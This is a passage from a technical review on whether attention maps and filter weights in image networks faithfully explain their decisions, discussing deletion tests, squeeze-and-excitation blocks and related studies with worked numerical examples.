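- Train the same network with equal weights. If it does just as well, the task doesn't need attention, and the weights have little to explain. This happened on some of the datasets that Jain and Wallace had used.
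- Train the network several times from different random starts. The variation in the weights gives a baseline for judging how unusual an alternative set is.
- Train a whole network to produce different weights but the same outputs. This is harder than finding new weights for one passage at a time.
- Give the weights to a simpler network that processes each word separately. If they improve its accuracy, they contain information about which words matter.

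In the last test, the weights from ordinary training helped the simpler network more than equal weights or the deliberately different ones did. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention can provide an explanation on some tasks, even if other explanations are possible. They disagreed with Jain and Wallace partly about what counts as an explanation. Jain and Wallace wanted different weights to lead to different outputs, which would make the explanation close to unique.

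### Masking regions, comparing people and substituting maps

Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, tested soft attention in a network that predicts a steering command from dashboard video. A convolutional network turns each frame into a grid of features, an attention mechanism weights the grid positions, and a recurrent network makes the prediction. Kim and Canny grouped the highly weighted positions into separate regions, masked each region in the input, and measured how much the prediction changed. They used three datasets totaling 16 hours of driving.

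Some of the highlighted regions influenced the steering and others were spurious. Removing the spurious ones from the display left a simpler map, which included many features that human drivers use. Kim and Canny therefore treated the highlighted regions as possible causes and used a separate test to find the real ones.

Masking one region at a time can miss causes that duplicate each other. Suppose the lane markings on either side of the car are each enough to keep it straight. Masking either one alone changes nothing because the other remains, so the test would label both as spurious. Masking them together would reveal their influence, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of regions.

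Das and colleagues (2016) compared model attention with human attention in *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*. To make a human attention map for each question, they gave people a blurred photograph and asked them to sharpen the parts they needed to answer the question. The researchers then measured how similarly people and networks ranked the areas of the image, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

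The maps of the best attention network had an average correlation of about 0.26 with the human maps, compared with about 0.62 between different people. A model that predicts where people tend to look but doesn't read the question scored about 0.50, probably because both its maps and the human ones favour the centre of the picture. The networks' maps were not very plausible by human standards, but the study doesn't test whether they were faithful. If a network answered questions about the weather from the colour of the ground, a map highlighting the ground would seem implausible to people but would correctly show what the network used.

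In *Counterfactual Attention Learning for Fine-Grained Visual Categorization and Re-identification*, Rao and colleagues (2021) replaced the learned map with random maps, equal weights or maps shuffled from other images, and kept the features the same. They then subtracted the resulting class scores from the scores under the learned map. In the two-position example, equal weights would raise "cat" from 0.48 to 1.05 and lower "dog" from 0.42 to 0.30, so if the image shows a cat, the learned map has made the decision worse.

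Rao and colleagues used this difference as a training signal. An additional loss rewards the network when the learned map favours the correct class more than the replacement does, and they report that this improved recognition of similar categories such as bird species. The method can show that a map affects the label, which is one of the conditions for an explanation. But a network trained this way will tend to pass the same substitution test because it was optimised to do so, and it can increase the difference by getting worse with replacement maps as well as by getting better with its own. The difference also measures the effect of the whole map, so it doesn't show that the brightest position contributed the most.

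### Regions that count against the answer

The studies on both sides of the text dispute measured how much each input mattered and ignored whether it helped or hurt the prediction. This is the criticism made by Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*. Their test takes the input $x^*$ with the largest explanation weight, removes it, and measures the change in the network's confidence in its original prediction $\hat y$:

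$$\Delta C = f(x)_{\hat y} - f(x \setminus x^*)_{\hat y}$$

If the explanation gives $x^*$ a positive weight, removing $x^*$ should lower the network's confidence, so $\Delta C$ should be positive. If confidence rises instead, $x^*$ was suppressing the prediction, although its weight marked it as support. Liu and colleagues call this a violation.

They tested networks on six tasks, one of which was answering questions about images. Among the image networks, StrongBaseline weights positions in a grid of ResNet-101 features and so has the kind of soft map at issue here. BUTD weights the features of detected objects, and VisualBERT and LXMERT are transformers that also use detected objects. (The models that Liu and colleagues label "CNN" process text.)

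The table shows how often each explanation committed a violation on two text datasets and on VQA 2.0, a set of questions about photographs.

| Explanation | Yelp reviews | AG News | VQA 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Weight times gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |
| Weight times the size of the gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |
| Weight times the sign of the gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |

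On VQA 2.0, removing the input with the largest attention weight made the network more confident in 40 percent of cases. If removal raised or lowered confidence at random, the figure would be 50 percent. Choosing the input by the product of its weight and the weight's gradient reduced the figure to 6 percent, as one would expect if that product approximates the input's contribution.

Liu and colleagues emphasise the sign of the gradient, since raw attention weights are always positive and can't mark an input as harmful. Their figures suggest that the gradient's size matters about as much. Weights multiplied by the size are also always positive, yet they produced slightly fewer violations on VQA 2.0 than weights multiplied by the sign. Multiplying by the size changes which input ranks highest, so part of the problem with raw attention is that it often gives the most weight to the wrong region.

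A violation doesn't always mean that a region contained evidence against the label. In the cat and dog example, position 1 adds 0.08 to the "cat" score and 0.40 to the "dog" score. With a softmax over the two scores, the network's confidence in "cat" is 51 percent. Setting position 1's weight to zero raises this to 59 percent, because the "dog" score falls more. Rescaling the remaining weight to 1 changes the scores to 2.0 and 0.1 and raises the confidence to 87 percent.

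The result depends on how the input is removed. Liu and colleagues averaged over three methods: deleting the input, setting its attention weight to zero, and replacing it with a blank. Averaging makes the figures less dependent on any one method, but some of the violations may occur because weight is redistributed to other regions.

The test also treats a rise of a tenth of a percentage point the same as a rise of 50 points, and it examines only the top-ranked input. Inputs ranked second usually did help the prediction, which may be why raw attention from BUTD and LXMERT still did well on tests that remove many inputs at once, despite violations in about 40 percent of cases. In the text networks, violations became more common as Liu and colleagues added layers, which fits the idea that the weights explain less about the decision when there is more processing around them.

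### An audit of wafer images

In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) ran deletion tests on images of semiconductor wafers. Each image marks the working and failed chips on a wafer, and the failures form patterns such as rings, scratches and clusters. They trained four networks to recognise these patterns: a ResNet18 with CBAM, a DenseNet121 without attention, and two vision transformers, Swin-Tiny and ViT-Tiny.

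The first of these studies doesn't measure whether CBAM's soft attention maps are faithful. CBAM computes a spatial map, but Jia and colleagues instead scored a Grad-CAM map, which they computed from the features after the last CBAM module. They show CBAM's own maps only as pictures for an example wafer.

For ViT-Tiny, Jia and colleagues used attention rollout, which combines the network's attention weights across all its layers. They compared these maps with a random order of pixels and with RISE, a method that hides random parts of the image thousands of times and gives higher scores to pixels that were visible when the network's confidence was high. They then set pixels to zero, most important first. The table gives the average confidence during this process for one training run of each network, so a lower number means that the important pixels were ranked earlier. For the last column,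 they blurred the pixels instead.

| Network and map | Map's order | Random order | RISE | Map's order, with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 with CBAM, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.498 | 0.091 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.508 | 0.130 | 0.681 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.475 | 0.096 | 0.700 |
| ViT-Tiny, attention rollout | 0.221 | 0.480 | 0.093 | 0.693 |

Grad-CAM on the CBAM network was hardly better than a random order. Its maps showed almost the same blob in the upper left corner for every type of defect. One likely reason is the small grid. An ordinary ResNet18 shrinks a 64 by 64 image to 2 by 2 positions by its last stage, so the map has only four values and can only rank the quarters of the wafer. On 256 by 256 photographs of manufactured products, where the grid would be 8 by 8, Grad-CAM on the same type of network scored 0.413 and RISE scored 0.886. The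 poor result on wafers is therefore weak evidence against Grad-CAM in general, and it is not evidence for or against CBAM's map.

The ViT result does concern built-in weights. Grad-CAM applied to the same ViT scored 0.492, no better than random, so on these images the network's own attention weights were a far better guide to its decisions than the gradient map. Using only the last layer's weights gave an average of 0.367 over three training runs, compared with 0.211 for the full rollout. However, in ViT-Tiny, a transformer, attention carries all the information between patches. In a convolutional network, convolutions carry most of the information between regions, so the result may not apply there.

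The ranking also depended on how Jia and colleagues removed the pixels. With blurring, ViT-Tiny lost its large advantage and the CBAM network came first. The background of a wafer image has a value of zero, so setting a failed chip to zero erases the failure completely, while blurring leaves some of the pattern. A deletion score therefore depends on the network, the map and the removal method.

On the product photographs, ViT-Tiny's maps overlapped with the real defects more than the other three networks' maps did, but they scored worst in the deletion test, so a person judging by eye would have preferred the least faithful maps.

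CBAM's map would be simple to test directly. Jia and colleagues placed a CBAM module after each stage of the network, so no skip connection leads around the last module. One could rank the positions by that module's spatial map and delete them in order, or replace the map with equal weights and count how many predicted labels change.

### Training the map to cover the object

If a map highlights the background, one response is to train the network until the map moves to the object. *CAMAL* (Hundal, Dong and colleagues, 2026) does this using segmentation masks, which label the pixels that belong to the object. The method computes a map for each training image and averages its values inside the mask, $\alpha$, and outside it, $\beta$. It then adds $\lambda(\beta - \alpha)$ to the loss, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the term. If the map averages 0.7 on the object and 0.2 on the background,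 the difference $\beta - \alpha$ is −0.5, and training pushes it lower.

The map that Hundal and colleagues call the model's "attention" is again a Grad-CAM map. Their training changes the network so that Grad-CAM produces a different map, but it doesn't add a selector or weight any features. They tested three convolutional networks (ResNet-18, ConvNeXt-T and EfficientNet-B0), two transformers (ViT-B/16 and SwinV2-T) and MaxViT-T, which combines the two designs. The images were breast ultrasound scans and photographs of pets and flowers.

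The maps moved onto the objects. For ResNet-18 on the pet photographs, the overlap between map and object was 67.1 percent, compared with 2.5 percent for a baseline that used rougher target regions from CLIP. In deletion tests over all the networks and datasets, average confidence was 39 percent lower than the baseline's. When Hundal and colleagues started with a black image and restored the highest-ranked pixels first, average confidence was 35.3 percent higher than the baseline's.

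The baseline was very weak, though. A map that highlighted the entire photograph would have an overlap equal to the object's share of the picture, which for a pet is usually far more than 2.5 percent. Beating a baseline that almost completely misses the animal doesn't show that the new map is highly faithful.

It's also unclear whether CAMAL changed what the networks relied on. A network trained without CAMAL may already classify pets mainly from the animal, even if its Grad-CAM map highlights other regions. In that case, CAMAL would have corrected the map without much changing how the network classifies. One could check this by using the segmentation mask to delete the same object pixels from images given to networks trained with and without CAMAL. If confidence fell equally fast in both, the improvement would be in the map.

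The accuracy results leave this possibility open. EfficientNet-B0 recognised 85.4 percent of the pets with CAMAL and 85.7 percent with the CLIP regions, although the overlap was 71.3 percent with CAMAL and 4.4 percent with the CLIP regions. CAMAL improved accuracy over ordinary training in most cases, for example from 73.9 to 78.2 percent for ResNet-18 on pets, but it lowered ViT-B/16's accuracy on the same photographs from 86.6 to 84.0 percent.

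Making a saliency map look more plausible can make it less faithful. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models*, left the networks unchanged and trained only how feature maps and gradients were combined into a saliency map, so that the maps resembled records of human gaze. This made the maps more plausible but less faithful for the image classifiers, ResNet-50 and Xception, and improved both plausibility and faithfulness for networks that detect vehicles and people in street scenes. One possible reason is that a detector has to find the same objects that people were looking for, whereas a classifier can use any feature that distinguishes the categories.

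### Attention maps as partial explanations

Attention weights can still help explain a decision. If a network's classifier is linear and receives only the weighted sum, each position's contribution to a class score is its attention weight multiplied by the evidence for that class at that position. Jetley and colleagues built networks of this kind, so one could compute these products to get a separate map for each class that accounts exactly for its score. The map would have no error from linear approximation, but it would still be in terms of deep features that draw on wide areas of the image.

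Weights are also more informative where they are small. If the evidence at every position is at most 5 in size, a position with a weight of 0.001 can change the score by at most 0.005. Each position in a dark area of the map can therefore have had only a small effect on the score, while positions in a bright area may or may not have had a large one. This is a weaker version of the exclusion argument for glimpses. It fails if features can bypass the map, and many small contributions can add up. Together, 190 positions with this weight could change the score by as much as 0.95.

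The maps can also locate objects. Jetley and colleagues turned their maps into outlines and compared them with the true outlines of objects in a separate set of photographs. They had trained the networks only on category labels, without object locations.

| Map | Airplanes | Cars | Horses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention at three layers of VGG | 48.1% | 61.2% | 41.0% |
| Attention at two layers of VGG | 35.0% | 29.0% | 29.3% |
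| Class activation map from VGG | 10.1% | 19.8% | 29.6% |
| Best traditional saliency method | 51.8% | 55.2% | 47.0% |

The figures measure the overlap between the predicted and true outlines, for networks trained on CIFAR-10. A class activation map is a saliency map that applies the classifier's learned weights to each position separately. The built-in attention maps with three layers overlapped much more with the objects than the class activation maps did, so the attention weights contain information about what is in the image. But traditional saliency methods, which don't explain any classifier's decision, did better on airplanes and horses, so a map that finds the object doesn't necessarily explain the label.

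Whether maps help people is a separate question. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, divided 180 people into nine groups and showed them a VGG-16 network's predictions on bird photographs. One group received no explanations, and each of the others received a different kind. The participants then judged when the network would be right or wrong. Those who received heatmaps did no better than those who received no explanations.

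The five kinds of heatmap, including Grad-CAM, were all saliency maps, which Akula and Zhu call attention. VGG-16 has no soft attention, so the study can't show whether built-in attention weights would help. People were significantly better at judging the network when the explanation described how a change to the image would have changed the answer, or measured how much a concept such as stripes had mattered. A heatmap shows where a bird's wing is but not whether the network used the wing's colour, shape or pattern, and the same limitation would apply to any map of locations.

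## Whether the weights on filters explain the decision

Filter weights might show what a map of locations can't, since each filter detects its own pattern. A weight can explain why a particular photograph got its label only if it varies from image to image, it affects the decision, and a person can say what its filter detects.

### How squeeze-and-excitation weights vary

In *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks*, Hu and colleagues examined the variation by giving a trained ResNet-50 with SE blocks 50 photographs from each of four ImageNet categories: goldfish, pug, plane and cliff. They then averaged the weights over each category's photographs for 50 filters in each of several blocks.

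In the early blocks, the four categories had almost the same average weights. In later blocks the weights differed clearly between categories, most of all in the last block of the fourth stage and the first block of the fifth. In the next block, most of the weights were close to 1, so the block passed on its feature maps almost unchanged. The final block had similar weights for all four categories, apart from a modest difference in overall scale.

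An average over 50 photographs can hide variation. A filter with a weight of 0.2 on half the goldfish photographs and 0.8 on the other half has the same average as a filter whose weight is always 0.5. Hu and colleagues also plotted the spread within two of the categories, and found that weights also varied between photographs of goldfish, particularly in the later layers.

The fifth stage's first block has some of the most category-specific weights in the network, yet leaving out all three of the stage's blocks hardly raised the error. If the smaller network was trained without them, its other layers could have learned to compensate, so this result doesn't settle whether the weights mattered in the network that had them. But it does show that a weight can depend strongly on the category without being needed to recognise it. Similarly, dasNet's filter weights were enough to guess many labels,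 but that doesn't show that the network needed them to classify the images.

### Weights that hardly change

Huang, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Stripe Observation Guided Inference Cost-free Attention Mechanism*, report that filter weights barely depend on the image. When they plotted the SE weights of a ResNet-50 for many ImageNet photographs, they saw stripes, because each filter had nearly the same weight for every image. The standard deviation of a filter's weight across images was close to zero for almost all filters. They also found stripes in other people's networks for detecting and outlining objects, but not in spatial attention, whose maps differ from image to image.

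Constant weights couldn't explain individual decisions, though the network might still need them, as it needs its other learned numbers.

It is hard to judge how far this conflicts with the earlier analysis. Both groups studied SE blocks in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and they agree about the early layers. In the later layers, Hu and colleagues could tell the categories apart by the weights on the filters. A spread that looks negligible next to the differences between filters may still be large enough to distinguish categories.

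Some of the uniformity also comes from the sigmoid. Its slope is at most 0.25, so a change of 0.4 in a filter's score changes its weight by at most 0.1. Small changes in the weights can still add up. Suppose 256 weights each shift by 0.02 from one image to the next, every shift favours "cat" over "dog", and a shift of 1 in any one weight would change the gap between the "cat" and "dog" scores by 0.5 points. Together, the shifts change the gap by 2.56 points, although each weight looks constant.

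Huang and colleagues also tracked the weights on 20 filters for three images during training. Most of the weights had stopped changing by the 30th pass over the data, when the training schedule first cut the learning rate by 90 percent. This is evidence that the weights settle, but it doesn't show whether they differ between images, because a weight could settle at 0.2 for one photograph and at 0.8 for another.

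### The gain from constant weights

This observation led to a method called ASR, which deliberately makes the weights the same for every image. An SE block normally computes its weights from the averages of the feature maps. ASR instead gives the block a learned list of numbers that doesn't depend on the image. After training, one can multiply the resulting weights into the neighbouring convolution or batch normalization and delete the block. The finished network then has the same form and speed as one that never had attention.

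Constant weights still helped. On ImageNet, ASR raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.13 to 76.70 percent. In an object detector built on ResNet-101, average precision (a combined measure of how well a detector finds and locates objects) was 39.0 without attention, 40.2 with constant weights, 40.5 with ordinary SE blocks, and 40.9 with both. Constant weights therefore gave four fifths of the SE blocks' gain in detection.

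Learning the list also made little difference to accuracy. A 164-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 reached 74.32 percent without a block, 75.36 percent with the learned list, and 75.18 percent with every number in the list fixed at 0.1.

Ordinary SE blocks could help through weights that change with the image or through an effect on training. ASR keeps only the effect on training, and it still improved accuracy. It is less certain how much of the SE gain on ImageNet this effect explains. *Linear Context Transform Block* (Ruan, Wen and colleagues, 2019) reports that adding ordinary SE blocks to a plain ResNet-50 raised accuracy by 1.16 points from 76.15 percent. That is about twice the gain from ASR, which started from almost the same accuracy. The two groups used different batch sizes, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a good part of the benefit comes from training and that weights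 specific to the image may supply much of the rest.

### Small weights on strong responses

Ruan and colleagues wanted to know which filters get low weights. They averaged each filter's response and its weight over the whole ImageNet validation set, then sorted the filters by average response. Filters with larger average responses, positive or negative, tended to have smaller weights.

They infer that strongly responding filters are generally less useful, and that the block learns to suppress them. This doesn't follow from the weights. Suppose one filter has an average response of 10 and a weight of 0.3, and another has a response of 1 and a weight of 0.9. After weighting, the responses are 3 and 0.9, so the filter with the lower weight still sends the stronger signal to the next layer. The block may just be making the responses more similar in size. Ranking the filters' importance by weight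 would put these two in the wrong order.

The finding also compares filters with one another, using averages over all images. It doesn't show that a given filter's weight is lower on images where that filter responds more strongly. The same pattern would appear if each filter had its own fixed weight, small for filters with strong average responses and large for those with weak ones, so the result fits well with weights that hardly vary from image to image.

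To learn this pattern more directly, Ruan and colleagues designed the Linear Context Transform (LCT) block. It divides the filters into groups and standardises their averages within each group. Each filter then gets a score from its own standardised average alone:

$$a_c = \sigma(w_c\,\hat z_c + b_c)$$

where $\hat z_c$ is the standardised average, $w_c$ and $b_c$ are learned numbers, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. If a group holds two filters with averages of 1 and 3, their standardised values are −1 and 1. With $w_c = -1$ and $b_c = 1$ for both, the scores are 2 and 0 and the weights are 0.88 and 0.50. The averages become 0.88 and 1.50, so one filter is now 1.7 times as loud as the other instead of three times.

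ResNet-50 was 77.45 percent accurate with LCT and 77.31 percent with SE, a difference of 70 images out of 50,000. A rule that weights each filter mostly by how strongly it responds compared with its group therefore works about as well as the SE block, which compares all the filters. LCT worked best when training started from $w_c = 0$ and $b_c = 1$, which gives every filter an initial weight of 0.73 on every image.

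*Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks* describes the block as emphasising informative features and suppressing less useful ones, and many later papers repeat this. *Multifractal Recalibration of Neural Networks for Medical Imaging Segmentation* (2025) looked for such filtering in networks that outline structures in medical images and found no strong evidence of it, at least where attention improved the results. In the most accurate network for skin lesions, the block weakened most channels only mildly.

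If the weights mainly even out differences in how strongly filters respond, a weight's raw value reflects the filter's usual strength more than the photograph. But the difference between the weight and that filter's average weight could explain a single decision.

### Replacing each weight by its average

One can test this directly in a trained network. Record every filter's weight on a large set of images, take the average

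$$\bar a_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} a_c(x_n)$$

and run the network again with $\bar a_c$ in place of $a_c$. If a photograph keeps its label, its own weights were not needed for that label. Take again the classifier that answers "cat" when filter A has the higher average and "dog" otherwise, and suppose that both filters have an average weight of 0.5.

| Photograph | Averages of A and B | Its own weights | Answer | Answer with average weights |
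|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | 0.2 and 0.8 | Dog (0.2 and 1.6) | Dog (0.5 and 1.0) |
| 2 | 2 and 1.5 | 0.3 and 0.9 | Dog (0.6 and 1.35) | Cat (1.0 and 0.75) |

The weights strongly favour filter B for both photographs, so someone reading them would explain both answers the same way. But the weights determined the answer only for the second photograph.

Replacing the weights in a trained network with their averages would show what that network's own weights do. ASR doesn't test this, because it learns its constants during training and the filters adapt to them. The share of labels that changed would also help show how constant "near-constant" weights are in practice. Using each category's average instead of the overall average would show whether differences among photographs of the same category also matter.

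### Bypassing one module

Direct tests of filter weights as explanations are rare. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, reports that several studies found standard attention weights unable to give true explanations, in convolutional networks as well as transformers, but this finding is about attention in general. In the closest recent test, *Understanding the Effect of Visual Attention in CNNs* (2026), Puhan and Priya switched off one attention module in a trained network and measured the effect on the margin, the correct category's score minus the highest score among the other categories.

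They also asked whether the effect can be predicted without running the rest of the network again. For a module that weights filters, their prediction amounts to

$$\Delta M \approx \sum_c (a_c - 1)\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial M}{\partial x_{c,i,j}}\,x_{c,i,j}$$

where $M$ is the margin without the module and $x_{c,i,j}$ is the response of filter $c$ at one position. If a filter has a weight of 0.4, a response of 5 at a single position and a derivative of 0.2 there, the module changes the margin by −0.6 × 5 × 0.2 = −0.6. If the derivative is −0.2, the same weight raises the margin by 0.6. Two filters with equal weights and equal responses can therefore push the decision in opposite directions, and only the derivative tells them apart.

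Puhan and Priya tested CBAM and another module, SimAM, on CIFAR-100. SimAM uses a fixed formula to give every position in every feature map its own weight. In one experiment, they trained versions of ResNet-18 with a single module in one of its four stages. The table compares the predicted change in the margin with the actual change. The average error is in the units of the network's scores.

| Stage with the module | SimAM, correlation | SimAM, average error | CBAM, correlation | CBAM, average error |
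|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −0.16 | 21.67 | −0.04 | 11.16 |
| Second | 0.28 | 7.45 | 0.68 | 14.39 |
| Third | 0.92 | 0.45 | 0.77 | 5.32 |
| Fourth | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

The prediction is almost perfect in the last stage. Little follows the module there except averaging and a linear classifier, so weights, responses and derivatives together account for nearly the whole effect. The prediction is useless in the first stage, and for SimAM it got the direction of the effect right on only 35 percent of the images. The formula is exact as long as no later unit switches on or off. Disabling the first-stage module switched 30 to 36 percent of the later units on or off, compared with about 8 percent for the last stage.

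This is good evidence that a late module affects the decision, and that one can work out how. But the module doesn't always improve accuracy. ResNet-18 was 76.45 percent accurate with CBAM in the last stage and 76.88 percent accurate without any attention.

Switching off a CBAM module removes its selection but also strengthens every response, because the module's weights are all below 1. The next layer is a batch normalization whose stored constants fit the weakened responses. A module that multiplied everything by 0.5 would select nothing, yet removing it would double the responses and could shift the margin a great deal. Replacing the weights with their averages would avoid most of this problem. In the formula, one would write $a_c - \bar a_c$ instead of $a_c - 1$ and compute the derivatives with the average weights in place.

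Puhan and Priya always measure the margin of the correct category, so for a misclassified photograph they explain how the module moved the network towards or away from the right answer, but not why the network gave the wrong one. They also switch off CBAM's filter weights and its spatial map together rather than separately, and they don't test SE blocks.

### Keeping only the filters that preserve the answer

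Another approach treats a set of filters as the explanation. In *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2018) attach a gate to every filter of a trained network. For each image, they search for gate values that keep the network's prediction close to the original while pushing as many gates as possible to zero. The filters whose gates stay open form the "critical path" for that image. The network doesn't use these gates in normal operation, so they are closer to a saliency map over filters than to filter attention.

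Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021) show in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* that the smallest set of filters that preserves a prediction need not contain the reason for it. Closing some gates changes the input to later units, so a unit that was inactive in the original network can start to respond, and the prediction can then depend on that unit.

Suppose filter A has a response of 3, filter B has a response of 4, and a later unit D computes max(0, 3 − B). The "cat" score is A + D. In the original network, D is 0 and the whole score of 3 comes from A. If the search closes the gates on A and B, D rises to 3 and the score is still 3. The path then consists of D alone, which contributed nothing to the original decision. Keeping only A also gives a score of 3 with one open gate, so nothing in the search favors the correct explanation.

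Khakzar and colleagues instead select units by how much each contributes to the output in the original network. For filter attention, this means that getting the same label with only the highest-weighted filters would not be enough to show that those filters produced the original prediction.

### What a filter detects

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) describes an automatic method for naming what each filter detects. It uses about 63,000 images in which people have marked the pixels that belong to more than a thousand concepts, such as colours, textures, parts and objects. For each filter, the method keeps the strongest 0.5 percent of responses over all the images and measures how well their locations overlap with the pixels marked for each concept. The score is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover together.

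A filter counts as a detector for a concept if its score is above 0.04. If the filter's strong responses cover 100 pixels, the concept covers 900, and 40 pixels belong to both, the score is 40/960, or just under 0.042. This filter would count as a detector even though 60 percent of its strongest responses lie outside the concept. With this method, filters in lower layers mostly match colours and textures, while more filters in higher layers match objects and their parts.

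A filter's name also comes from its strongest responses, while its weight multiplies all of them. An SE block computes the weights from the filters' average responses over all positions, and weak responses may make up most of an average. A filter named "dog" can therefore get a high weight on a photograph without a dog if it responds faintly to something else at many positions.

Bau and colleagues also replaced a layer's filters with random mixtures of them. The mixtures kept all the layer's information, but far fewer of them matched a concept. Single filters are thus better aligned with nameable concepts than chance would produce, though a network doesn't need this alignment to classify well.

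Many filters respond to several unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a unit in an Inception network that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. A high weight on this unit could mean that the network strengthened evidence for a cat or for a car. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) tries to separate these meanings by tracing which lower-layer filters drive the unit on each image, then grouping these causes and treating each group as a separate feature. A weight on the original unit multiplies all of these features by the same number, so it can't strengthen the cat feature while weakening the car feature.

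Looking at a filter's map for a particular photograph helps narrow down what its weight means. If the strong responses all lie on a cat's face, the weight acted mainly on evidence about the face. Whether that evidence counted for or against "cat" still depends on the later layers. Lindsay and Miller found that strengthening some filters strongly tuned to a category made the network less likely to recognise that category.

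### Separate masks for each attribute

Training can also tie a network's filters to named properties. Kimura and Tanaka (2019) do this in *Interpretation of Feature Space using Multi-Channel Attentional Sub-Networks* for photographs of faces labelled with 40 attributes, such as "smiling" and "black hair". One shared convolutional network produces 128 feature maps. Each attribute has its own small classifier and mask, with a separate mask value for every position in every map. A penalty on large mask values pushes each classifier to rely on few responses. Kimura and Tanaka also train the shared network to rebuild the photograph, to improve its features.

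The design addresses a weakness of SE blocks, whose weights are the same for every possible answer, by letting the masks for "smiling" and "mouth slightly open" differ on the same face. Kimura and Tanaka show the three most important maps for several attributes. The masks for an open mouth concentrate on the mouth, while those for smiling also cover the eyes, which seems sensible.

Attributes that people would group together mostly had similar masks. The mask for "black hair" was most similar to the one for "blond hair", followed by those for brown hair, baldness, hats and grey hair. These attributes all concern the top of the head, but black and blond hair are nearly opposites. The masks seem to show which responses are relevant to an attribute, but not whether they count for or against it. A filter that responds to bright hair would be useful to both the black hair and blond hair classifiers,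 with opposite signs.

The account of individual filters is less reliable. The paper lists filter 50 among those used for smiling but not for an open mouth, then in the next sentence lists it among those used for both. The classifiers also multiply the features by one plus the mask, as the Residual Attention Network does, so a mask value of zero leaves the features unchanged. The 2019 evidence consists of pictures, correlations and an average accuracy of 92.05 percent, none of which shows that the filters with high mask values produced the answers.

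A follow-up by Kimura and Tanaka (2020), *New Perspective of Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, comes closer to such a test. It drops the 1 added to the mask, so that a mask value of zero removes a response. Kimura and Tanaka then delete one filter from each pair with highly correlated masks, on the assumption that the two do the same job. Accuracy stayed higher than when they deleted filters at random. This suggests that the masks show which filters are redundant, but random deletion is an easy baseline to beat, and a filter's redundancy doesn't explain any particular answer.

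They also applied a curve to the trained network's masks that makes large values larger and small ones smaller. In one setting, the curve changes 0.8 to 0.92 and 0.2 to 0.08. This change made the network more accurate on noisy photographs, so the mask values do affect its answers.

In their follow-up, Kimura and Tanaka also propose a useful standard. They call a model predictable to humans if people can easily foresee how its output will change when someone alters the model. Filter weights would meet this standard if a person who knew that a filter detects stripes could say how the model's output for "zebra" would change when the filter's weight fell from 0.9 to 0.1. Kimura and Tanaka report no experiment with people, so it is unknown whether their masks meet the standard.

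### Filter weights for separate regions

Roberts, Tummala and colleagues (2026) write in *Region Aware Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks for Image Segmentation* that SE and its variants are limited because their filter weights lack location information, and that interpreting these networks requires an outside tool such as Grad-CAM. The paper's modules divide the image into regions, average each feature map within each region, and run the same small layers on every region's averages. Each filter then has one weight per region instead of one for the whole image.

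The regions can be squares of a grid, patches of similar colour, or soft regions that the network learns. With soft regions, every position belongs partly to each region. If a position belongs 75 percent to a region where a filter's weight is 0.9 and 25 percent to one where it is 0.1, the filter's weight there is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. Another version takes its regions from the Grad-CAM maps of a separate, trained classifier, so the network uses saliency maps in its own computation.

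A map of the learned regions shows where a set of filter weights applied. Roberts and colleagues present these regions as a form of interpretability that needs no later analysis. But with several hundred filters, each region has as many weights, and one would still have to find out what those filters detect and whether their weights changed the output.
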